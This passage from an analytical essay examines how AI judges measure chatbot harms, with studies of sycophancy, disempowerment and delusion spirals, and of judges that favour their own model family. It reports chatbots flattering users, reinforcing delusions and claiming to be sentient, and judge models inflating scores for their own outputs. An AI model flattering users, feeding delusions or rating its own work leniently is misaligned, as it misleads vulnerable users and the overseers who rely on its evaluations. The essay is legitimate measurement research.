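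The method also misses cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model discarded about 12% of those that the full ratings would have put at moderate or severe on at least one scale. Opus also assessed each conversation separately, so if someone asks in thirty chats whether to leave their partner, each chat may look like a mild request for advice.

#### Signs that harm occurred

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and often to have acted on it. In another 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing that they "regretted it instantly". The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, because many people would never return to the chat to report regret, and others might not realize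 that anything had gone wrong.

That is plausible, but it assumes that most of the detected cases are real. The team tuned these prompts on only a handful of positive examples. They argue that a prompt prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. But a detection rate of 0.048% shows only that false alarms are rare among all conversations. False alarms could still make up a large share of the few conversations that Claude flagged.

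A judge also can't always tell a distorted belief from a true one. If a user says her ex-husband is tracking her phone and Claude takes her seriously, the transcript may not show whether he is. Even a clear statement of regret is still the user's own account of what happened, and it doesn't show what the user would have done without Claude.

Users' approval doesn't help identify these cases. Conversations with at least moderate potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. The share was well below average only when users seemed to have acted against their values or made value judgments that weren't really theirs, presumably because many of them said they regretted it. A judge that treats thanks as evidence of success would therefore score some of the most worrying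 conversations highly.

Sharma and colleagues used the same prompts on more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential rose, especially from about June 2025, but they don't attribute the rise to any one cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave feedback. Better models could also raise the share by themselves. If 50 of 1,000 feedback conversations are worrying, and 500 complaints about simple errors disappear because the model improves, the worrying share doubles from 5% to 10% even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same.

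### Sycophancy and the bias toward harsh descriptions

A later study examines the model's behavior, which should be easier to judge. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check for sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise, and found it in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Staff checked a small number of the results by hand, using conversations that users had given permission to read.

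The rate of sycophancy was 18% where users pushed back against Claude and 9% where they didn't. Anthropic concludes that Claude is more likely to be sycophantic under pressure. That may well be true, but the definition of sycophancy would produce part of the gap even if it weren't. One of the judge's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that criterion if the user never objects. Users who object are also sometimes right, and the judge then has to tell whether Claude corrected a mistake or just gave in.

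Anthropic used the findings to train newer models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. In this stress test, the models continued real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had already been sycophantic. The test measures how well a model recovers from earlier sycophantic replies, so the rate in ordinary conversations could have changed by more or less than half.

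Sycophancy is also one of the faults that Anthropic's own tool, Anthropic Insights, tends to exaggerate. In its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic says that one of the two reasons the tool often "assumes the worst" is the wording of the prompts for naming and describing groups. In these prompts, Anthropic tells Claude that groups clearly describing harmful behavior are "slightly preferred" and that it shouldn't hesitate to name harmful or sensitive topics. This helps find misuse, where a missed case may be worse than a false alarm, but it makes the descriptions a poor guide to how common harm is.

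The second reason is that Claude tends to name a problem, however small, when asked to characterize a conversation. It may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If a user asks whether a will needs two witnesses in England and Claude correctly says yes without hedging, it may later describe that answer as "overconfidence".

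The bias can grow when Claude summarizes a group of conversations, because the summary tends to emphasize the most worrying ones. A reader then sees a severe label beside a count that includes many mild cases. Anthropic advises against using such labels to make strong claims about how common a harm is. It also warns against citing the tool's published 3% error rate to support those claims, because that rate does not cover questions about Claude's behavior or users' emotions.

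The main rates in the disempowerment study are less exposed to this bias than its account of how distortion happens, because the judge chose the rates' ratings from a fixed scale that included "none". To find the most common mechanisms, Sharma and colleagues had Claude label the mechanisms in 132 group descriptions, which covered 7,200 conversations, or about 55 each. They then used the sizes of the groups to estimate how common each mechanism was. If a description mentions flattery because 20 of its 55 conversations contain it, the estimate can count all 55. Flattering agreement may be the leading mechanism, as the study found, but the percentages are rough.

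### The Oxford group's early results

The University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, one of the outside groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, used about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations to study how people feel while they use Claude. In early results reported by Anthropic, warmth from Claude was associated with more positive users, and refusal or disagreement with users pushing back. Users were more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric and seemed satisfied when it simply helped.

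These patterns within conversations don't show which side influences the other. Claude's warmth may cheer people up, but cheerful people may also draw warmer replies. The judge could also create some of the link, because it rates both sides from the same text. A friendly exchange may lead it to mark Claude as warm and the user as happy, even if the user was only being polite. Researchers could test this by having separate judges rate the two sides, each seeing only the messages it rates.

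The Oxford group also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment relate to one another in Claude conversations much as they do in a separate study of everyday web browsing. This could mean that people experience the two activities similarly, or it could reflect the ordinary meanings of the words, since a judge that labels someone "absorbed" will probably add "enjoying it" more readily than "frustrated", whatever the activity.

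Anthropic withdrew the results of one of the group's questions because of a suspected fault in its wording. Questions about feelings are especially prone to forced answers, since someone who asks for a table to be sorted alphabetically reveals almost nothing about their mood. Staff also redacted or removed 3.33% of the remaining groups, which covered 3.85% of conversations.

### What people see in the same replies

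*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit of chatbots and delusion, shows how far people themselves agree when they judge a chatbot's behavior. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user with, for example, an interest in conspiracies or the beginnings of mania. Two research assistants marked eight behaviors in each of ChatGPT's replies, and GPT-5, acting as a judge, marked the same behaviors. The table shows how well the raters agreed on whether six of the eight were present.

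| Behavior in the reply | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between GPT-5 and each person |
|---|---|---|
| Referring the user to outside help | 0.73 | 0.77 and 0.74 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 0.48 | 0.38 and 0.42 |
| Escalating the story or emotion | 0.45 | 0.53 and 0.49 |
| Pushing back | 0.24 | 0.34 and 0.30 |
| Sycophancy | 0.20 | 0.33 and 0.23 |
| Harmful advice | 0.13 | 0.20 and 0.20 |

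Agreement was good on referrals to a helpline, which are easy to recognize. It was poor on sycophancy, although companies often report sycophancy as a single percentage. The assistants often marked the same passage but disagreed about whether it was, for example, escalation or reinforcement of a delusion. Kirgis and colleagues say that more training and fewer overlapping categories could have improved agreement.

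For sycophancy, the judge agreed with each person more than the people agreed with each other. This doesn't mean the judge was more accurate. If two people apply a vague standard inconsistently, a judge that applies its own standard consistently can agree with each of them more than they agree with each other, even if its threshold is too strict or too lenient.

Large differences between models remained despite the disagreement. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o scored 7.4 per reply for harmful behaviors, weighted by strength, and GPT-5 scored 2.3. Kirgis and colleagues got the same main results whichever grader they used. As with time estimates, a grader can be good enough to compare two very different models even if its score for either one is doubtful.

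The audit also shows an advantage of companies' own measurements. Outside researchers usually test models through the API because it is easier to automate, but GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behaviors in the API, far worse than in the chat interface. A company that analyzes real conversations measures the product people actually use, but its figures can become outdated quickly. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior in the audit's scenarios, but by October it showed more helpful than harmful behavior.

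An audit that uses a simulated user can measure only what the model did, not how it affected a person's beliefs or health, because the user isn't real. In one such conversation, the simulated user claimed to be typing from an ambulance and then from a hospital, and ChatGPT responded as if this were true.

### When judges find too much harm, and when too little

Judges tend to find too much harm when the text resembles harm, and fiction is a clear case. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations that Claude rated as showing moderate vulnerability, in which people wrote long role-play stories about characters in crisis. Two users briefly mentioned their own distress or said they were working through trauma, but it was unclear what the stories meant to the others personally. Judges are also likely to make this error when a question presumes a fault, when a long conversation offers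 many chances for a false alarm, or when the harm is so rare that most mistakes occur in ordinary conversations.

AI systems tend to undercount harm that leaves no trace in the conversation or looks pleasant. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may not mention it again. In the disempowerment study, most of the users who seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs kept expressing them, and some thanked Claude. A judge that shares the model's view of a situation may rate harmful advice as good. People can also become dependent over months, through conversations that each look harmless.

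The same measurement can count novelists as people in crisis and miss people who hide their distress. These errors could happen to cancel out, leaving the total about right, but a company that used the flags to decide whom to help would still reach many of the wrong people. Only checking individual cases can reveal this problem.

### Starting from people who were harmed

Some researchers instead start with a known outcome and work back to the conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom belonged to a support group. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The researchers confirmed that 69 user messages expressed suicidal thoughts.

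Because the participants had reported harm, this material shows what damaging conversations can look like over a long period, which a one-week random sample can't. It doesn't show how common such conversations are, or that a chatbot's claim to be sentient predicts harm. People who came to no harm may have heard the same claim, so testing for a link would require a comparison group of unharmed users with similarly long conversations.

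Researchers can also use medical records, which, unlike transcripts, contain a clinician's assessment. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical center, where 61% of the cases of "AI psychosis" involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Such records include only people who received care and whose chatbot use became known, so they can't be used to calculate a rate among all users.

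Following up with ordinary users could connect the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance. If a company interviews only people whose conversations its judge flagged, it can learn how many flags were false alarms, but not how many harmed people the judge missed. To estimate that, it would also need to interview a random sample of the other users. The sample would have to be large because serious harm is likely to be rare among them.

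## Testing whether a judge favours its own model

In most of the studies described so far, the judge and the model it evaluates come from the same company. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output above what its quality warrants. If Claude has this tendency, the success rates it assigns to Claude's work are too high, and its time estimates may be too. A judge that overrates work may also overestimate how long a person would need to produce it.

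### Why a model's vote for itself proves little

A model may rate its own answers higher simply because they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and then rank all eight answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the eight judges together also put Opus 5 well ahead of the rest, so the figure does not by itself show strong self-preference. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, yet it still placed them higher than the other judges did.

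The early research didn't fully separate quality from favouritism. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models compare their own news summaries with other models'. They found that models tended to prefer their own, and that the models best at recognising their own writing preferred it most strongly. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, object that a model in such a test may choose its own text because that text is better. Newer experiments address this problem in several ways, and their results differ considerably.

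### Same answer, different judges

One solution is to have several judges assess the same answer, so that its quality can't explain any difference between their verdicts. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this with four families of downloadable models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pairing of the families' answers to each of 194 prompts. A family's "support" is the share of comparisons it won, with a split verdict counting as half a win.

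How much more support a judge gives its own family than the others is an unreliable measure of favouritism, because it also reflects the quality of the family's answers. The measure's correlation with quality was 0.95. By this measure, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased, with 62% support for Qwen's answers and 46% on average for the rest, while the Yi judge looked neutral, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest.

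Awuni and colleagues then compared the support each family's answers got from its own judge with the support they got from the other three. Qwen's answers got 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The gap was 7.6 points for both families, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The Yi judge had looked neutral only because its favoritism raised Yi's weak answers to the average.

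A judge can favor its own family's work without recognizing it. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of a text, and answers from these judges' own families were about twice as predictable to them, piece by piece, as other answers. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the judges' bias toward their own families shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the bias, since something else could make a text both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be favored.

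Ansari and colleagues applied the same principle to eight newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians, then ranked all eight models' unlabelled answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did.

The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5. The table compares the ranks and scores each judge gave its own answers with the averages the other judges gave those answers. It leaves out two of the eight judges.

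| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked it | Points higher than other judges scored it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The two columns can disagree because judges differ in strictness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, which could happen if it marks every model's answers down. Ansari and colleagues rely mainly on ranks because strictness doesn't affect them. But self-measurements are usually levels, such as "67% of conversations succeeded", which reflect the judge's strictness as well as any favoritism.

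The study has no independent standard of medical quality yet because physicians have not finished their review. If the seven other judges give too little weight to something that the eighth weights correctly, the eighth will look biased.

### Same judge, different answers

Another approach keeps the judge and replaces its answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that common tests confuse self-preference with incompetence. Those tests take questions a judge got wrong and measure how often it prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may not recognize the right answer either, so it may choose a wrong one no matter which model wrote it.

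The control is another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge compares its own wrong answer and the other model's, separately, with the same right answer, and only the extra support for its own counts as self-preference. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33% chance of being the better one, on average, and other models' wrong answers about 38%, so it showed no self-preference. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 54% and other models' about 34%, a self-preference of about 20 points.

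Across nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method would have measured. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 news-summary experiment, no self-preference remained. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more than their own.

That is strong evidence against the older method, but the 89.6% is an average over mostly small, older models. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias, and on a broad multiple-choice test Llama 3.3 70B kept 23 points. The control may also remove some real favoritism. The models tested include several sizes of Llama and Qwen, so some replacement answers may have come from the judge's own model family. A judge that favors its whole family would favor those answers too, which would shrink the measured gap.

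*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preference using pairs of equally good answers. Two models outside the experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. The researchers then counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own.

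Self-preference varies between language models. In this test, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

The surest way to establish quality is to use criteria that a program can check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria such as "no commas" or passing a software test, and looked only at outputs that failed them. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures and divided this by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On code, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right, and with so few errors, a small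 number of them can produce a large ratio. Both judges still showed bias by this test, even though the criteria were clear.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

Hiding the author's name is the simplest precaution, but two experiments got different results on how much the name matters. When Ansari and colleagues put the model's name on every answer in a sample of 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places without names to 1.15 with them. The judges evidently favored their own answers even without names.

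Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a much larger effect. To remove differences in writing style, they had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored the selections one at a time, from 1 to 7. Calling a selection "your own selection" raised its score by 0.43 points compared with attributing it to "another language model". The increase was nearly the same whether the label was true or false.

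Six of the ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled "your own" and lower scores to work labelled as another model's, compared with their scores for unlabelled selections. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. In a second experiment with research proposals, the "your own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility. The label therefore seems to affect what a judge looks for as well as how generously it scores.

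The wording may explain the conflict with the medical study. "Your own" directly identifies the work as the judge's, whereas a judge that sees "Claude Opus 5" has to connect the name with itself. Ansari's judges were also shown eight answers together, so visible differences between the answers may have mattered more than the names.

A neutral term is safer for self-measurement. Anthropic's published time prompt uses "the Assistant", which is better than "you". But a neutral term can't hide the author completely, because users often address a chatbot by name.

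### Why the results conflict

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned against its own answers in Yang's experiment and toward them on Pombal's coding tests. The two studies used different tasks and different standards of quality. Yang and colleagues relied on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini, which had a rank correlation of only 0.66. If those two models overrate Claude's answers, Claude's answer will often be slightly weaker than the other in a pair they rate as equal. A fair judge would then choose the other answer more often and appear biased against itself. A program that runs software tests has no preference for one model's answers, but it can only check narrow criteria.

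Self-preference also depends on the material being judged. Chae and colleagues found none without labels, after excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores and then accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Ansari's judges showed a lot of self-preference, also without labels. Chae's judges read lists of ready-made sentences, while Ansari's read answers that each model had written in its own words. This difference fits the idea that judges respond to familiar wording, but Chae and colleagues doubt that explanation because each model's selections also had a recognizable pattern.

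Roytburg's result conflicts with the others less than it appears to. It covers cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, while Awuni and Ansari compared judges on all answers. A judge could score its own mistakes no higher than other models' mistakes and still prefer its own style among good answers.

Prompting also reduces self-preference less than one might hope. Yang and colleagues asked judges to pick the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, then took a majority vote. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four highly biased models, but most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict had inconsistent effects in both Yang's and Roytburg's experiments, and sometimes increased the bias.

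### Order and length

Judges that compare answers can also favour one because of its position. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, their judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time. A judge choosing at random would do so half the time, so higher rates, such as the Gemma judge's 78.8%, suggest that the judge is choosing by position. Awuni's judges are older models, and correcting for position in Ansari's newer group did not change the 1.22-place result.

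This kind of order bias disappears when a judge reads one transcript at a time, because it isn't comparing two answers. The order in which the labels are listed could still matter, and shuffling them is an easy precaution.

Length remains a problem for single transcripts. In Ansari's medical questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points more out of 5. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since longer answers can be more complete. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports length bias in three of four judges, with a model called Skywork as the exception.

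In a usage study, length could therefore raise both a wordy model's success rate and its time estimates. Researchers could check this by removing the padding from a sample of replies, without changing the substance, and asking for the estimates again.

### From rival answers to single transcripts

The largest self-preference effects come from experiments in which a judge compares its own answer with competitors' answers. In a usage study, the judge normally assesses only one conversation at a time. Pombal and colleagues tested several formats and found significantly less self-preference when judges assessed one output than when they chose between two. They suggest that direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to recognise its own work.

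But the bias doesn't reliably disappear. Koyama and colleagues had 12 models score 54,000 image captions one at a time, and all 12 favoured their own, though GPT-4o only slightly. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, also had several models judge single responses. The judges were modestly more lenient toward their own model family, after accounting for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses were unacceptable. Chae's unlabelled selections are the exception, and they contained no text written by the models.

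A judge may favour a model simply because the two belong to the same family. In Awuni's experiment, no judge assessed its own output, and the whole effect came from family resemblance. This matters because a company's judge often reads work by other versions of its model. Anthropic's study of Claude Code, for example, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge seven months of sessions, some of them presumably with earlier models.

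Favouritism is therefore plausible when a judge decides whether a task succeeded, since that too is a judgement of whether the work is good enough. It is less certain for time estimates, because no judge in these experiments estimated how long work took, and a judge could admire a contract without thinking it took long to write. A judge has even less opportunity to reward its own work when it sorts conversations by subject. Transcripts also contain the user's words, tool outputs and error messages, which could weaken the effect of a familiar style. Experiments with essays or captions can't show how large any bias is in these measurements.

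### Two judges and two models

A direct test needs two judges and transcripts from both of their models. Suppose companies A and B each supply a judge, and both judges read the same transcripts one at a time, scoring each from 0 to 100 for success. These average scores are invented:

| | A's transcripts | B's transcripts | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Judge B | 66 | 68 | −2 |

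Judge A puts A's product 8 points ahead, and judge B puts it 2 points behind. The gap between these two differences is 8 − (−2) = 10 points. The quality of the work can't explain it, because both judges read the same transcripts. General strictness can't explain it either, because a judge that takes five points off everything doesn't change its own estimate of A's lead. If nothing else separates the judges, the 10 points are the sum of their biases:

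bias of judge A + bias of judge B = (72 − 64) − (66 − 68) = 10.

If the two biases are equal, each judge adds 5 points for its own model. Subtracting those points leaves scores of 67 and 64 from judge A, and 66 and 63 from judge B. Both judges then put A's product 3 points ahead, and judge A is one point more lenient than judge B.

Comparing the judges on A's transcripts alone would be simpler, but the difference of 72 − 66 = 6 points combines judge A's 5 points of bias with its extra point of leniency. The same comparison on B's transcripts gives 4 points. If the judges differed more in strictness, this method could even make a biased judge appear to underrate its own model, as may have happened with GPT-5.6 Terra's scores.

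The conclusion depends on the assumption that the points split equally. If all 10 points come from judge A, its corrected score for A's transcripts is 62, and B's product is ahead by 2. If they all come from judge B, A's product is ahead by 8. A third judge from an unrelated company or transcripts with known outcomes could help to divide the points.

Known outcomes would also help distinguish favouritism from better understanding. Judge A may score its own model higher because it better understands that model's habits, such as how it reports a finished coding task, and its score could then be the more accurate one. Researchers could follow Pombal and colleagues and select sessions whose final tests failed. If each judge labels more of its own model's failures as successes than the other judge does, better understanding is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

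For time estimates, ratios work better than differences. Suppose judge A estimates that A's conversations would take a person 1.5 times as long as B's, while judge B estimates 1.2 times. The two ratios differ by a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, so if the judges are equally biased, each inflates its own model's relative time by about 12%. That is small compared with the factor of two or three by which METR's judge typically missed the human estimates, so even if self-preference exists, it could be a minor source of error.

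If the judges give yes-or-no verdicts and disagree on a fifth of the transcripts, 1,000 transcripts from each product are enough to measure the gap to within about 4 percentage points. The two products' users can bring different tasks, because both judges see the same mix. Similar tasks are still better, because a judge that is unusually harsh on code would otherwise appear biased against whichever product has more programmers.

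Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because few companies will want to send customers' conversations to a competitor's model. A company could run a downloadable model on its own servers instead. Outside researchers could use logs that people have agreed to share, provided these include work by both models.

The same table can compare an old and a new version of one company's model. If a company replaces its product and its judge at the same time and the success rate rises from 67% to 72%, the product may have improved, or the new judge may be more lenient or more biased towards the new model's style. Having both judges score both sets of transcripts would help to distinguish these explanations.

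### What a mixed panel can and can't fix

Averaging scores from judges made by different companies can reduce the effect of each judge's favoritism. In the invented example, averaging the two judges gives 69 for A's product and 66 for B's. The 3-point lead is right if the biases are equal, but both scores are still 2.5 points too high because half of each average comes from a judge with a 5-point bias. With five judges from five companies, the same bias would add only one point to each score.

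Real panels show a similar improvement. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges from different families, which reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. Koyama and colleagues combined five models, with weights fitted to human ratings, and brought the bias close to zero. When one judge in Awuni's panels shared a family with one of the competitors, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

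A company could also leave its own model off the panel. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest reserving one family of models for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test. They warn that some bias may remain, because different companies train their models on much of the same text.

Shared training can also make judges miss the same failures. Suppose 50 of 100 sessions succeed, and in another 20 the user leaves without comment after a failure that the text doesn't reveal. If every judge counts those 20 as successes, each judge's success rate and the panel's average are 70% instead of 50%. The two-judge test shows no gap because neither judge favours a particular model.

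Adding more judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, n judges reduce random error as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges reduce it about as much as two independent judges. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli with this result in its title, "Nine judges, two effective votes".

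A judge can therefore be free of favoritism and still be inaccurate. Koyama's panel greatly reduced the bias, but its rank correlation with human ratings on the main test was 0.564, barely above the 0.561 of a single GPT-4o judge. On the questions where Awuni's two human annotators agreed, the balanced panel matched them only 57% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have matched them 42% of the time. Finding errors that all the judges share requires evidence from outside the models, such as human labels or recorded outcomes.

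## Checking against human labels and correcting the totals

A company can look for errors that judges share by checking their labels against a validation sample, a set of transcripts that people have also labelled or that the company can match to recorded facts. If it draws the sample properly, it can also use the errors found in a few hundred conversations to correct a total for a hundred thousand.

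### Drawing the sample

The sample should be drawn at random from the traffic the study describes, because a judge's accuracy can vary with the kind of conversation. But a purely random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 1% of conversations concern legal disputes, a random sample of 400 will contain about four.

Researchers can oversample a rare category if they record each conversation's chance of selection and weight it by the inverse of that chance. Suppose an AI judge labels 2,000 of 100,000 conversations as legal disputes. Human coders read 200 of those 2,000 and 200 of the other 98,000, so each conversation they read counts for 10 in the first group and 490 in the second. If they find 120 real disputes in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 120 × 10 + 1 × 490 = 1,690 conversations, or 1.7%. Without the weights, it would be 30%. The second group needs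 a large sample because finding two disputes there instead of one would raise the estimate to 2.2%.

The image-sharing site Pinterest does something similar every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a risk score to make suspicious items more likely to enter the sample. Pinterest never uses the score as a label, and every item has some chance of being selected.

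At least two people should label each conversation, without seeing the judge's answer or each other's. Their agreement before any discussion is the benchmark for the judge. Researchers should report agreement for each category, because a judge can be right 95% of the time overall and still get a rare category mostly wrong. They should also set aside part of the sample until the prompts are final, as Microsoft's team did, so that tuning doesn't inflate the score.

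### A worked design from Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed most of these steps. Alibaba had randomly assigned customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao to work with or without an AI agent that handled simple chats and handed workers the ones it couldn't finish. The researchers used Alibaba's own model, Qwen, to rate 7,541 chats for qualities such as empathy and information seeking, as a measure of how much effort workers made after taking over. Qwen also rated the mood and urgency of the customer's first message in 27,469 chats.

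For each measure, the team drew 500 chats at random. Two trained research assistants labelled them without seeing Qwen's ratings or knowing which workers had the AI agent. This matters because a labeller who expects AI to annoy customers may see more annoyance in chats where the worker had the agent. A usage study could hide the model's version for the same reason. The research assistants settled their disagreements by discussion, and the team compared the agreed labels with Qwen's. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.82 for the customer's mood during the chat to 1.00 for the urgency of the first message.

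These scores are much higher than the usual ones for topics and work activities. One reason may be that the assistants used the same rubrics and worked examples as the prompt. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether Qwen applies the rubric, but not of whether the rubric captures urgency. The prompt reserves the top urgency score for messages that use phrases such as "right now" or describe a deadline. People and models can both spot such phrases, but both would give a low score to a customer who had a deadline but was too polite to mention it.

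Qwen's labels barely changed over ten repeated runs, with kappa above 0.90, and another Qwen model's labels largely matched them, both of which are evidence of reliability. The list of Qwen's disagreements with the assistants is more useful for improving the judge. An example in the prompt rates "Why can't I use this coupon?" as slightly negative. When a customer asked nearly the same question about a different promotion but began with "Hello", Qwen rated the message neutral and the assistants rated it slightly negative. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the greeting.

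Wang and colleagues don't report how often the assistants agreed before discussion, so there is no human benchmark. A sample of 500 chats is large enough to estimate an overall share to within five percentage points, but if 1% of first messages are furious, it will contain only about five of them. One reported agreement rate, 94.99%, can't come from exactly 500 chats, since each chat would count for 0.2 percentage points, so presumably a few were left out. A table of counts for each label would have shown how many.

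### When nobody may read the conversations

Alibaba could let human assistants read customer service chats. But AI companies usually restrict access to conversations with their chatbots, so their researchers validate AI judges on substitutes for those conversations.

| Substitute | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|
| Transcripts that users submitted with feedback | People who never comment, and failures they didn't notice |
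| Transcripts from volunteers | Embarrassing subjects and confidential work |
| Public collections such as WildChat | Professional use, long agent sessions and newer models |
| Synthetic conversations | Muddled requests, and anything their author didn't think of |

Anthropic relied on such substitutes for its January 2026 report, and Appel and colleagues tested mainly for "directional accuracy", meaning roughly that a higher score should go with more of the thing measured. That is enough to rank tasks, but to correct the report's 67% success rate, Anthropic would need to know how often Claude labels failures as successes and successes as failures in ordinary traffic.

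Appel and colleagues also checked Claude's estimates without having anyone read the conversations. Claude had estimated how many years of education someone would need to understand each user's prompts, and the researchers compared these estimates with government data on the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree. The estimates were higher for occupations where more workers have one. This supports the averages for occupations, though Claude could still be wrong about many individual conversations.

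A company could also ask a random sample of users for permission to read their chats. Some would refuse, but the judge could label both groups' conversations to show how they differ in subject and length. If people with tax questions agree half as often as others, each one who does agree can count twice. This weighting fails if the judge makes different mistakes on the conversations that people won't share.

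### Why a good judge overcounts rare events

False alarms inflate counts of rare behavior just as they do counts of rare subjects. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations show signs that the user depends on the chatbot. A judge has a sensitivity of 95% (it flags 95% of the real cases) and a specificity of 97% (it correctly clears 97% of the other conversations). It flags 950 real cases and 2,970 of the other 99,000 conversations, so the measured rate is 3.9% when the true rate is 1%.

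Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.0392 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0092 / 0.92 = 0.01, or 1%.

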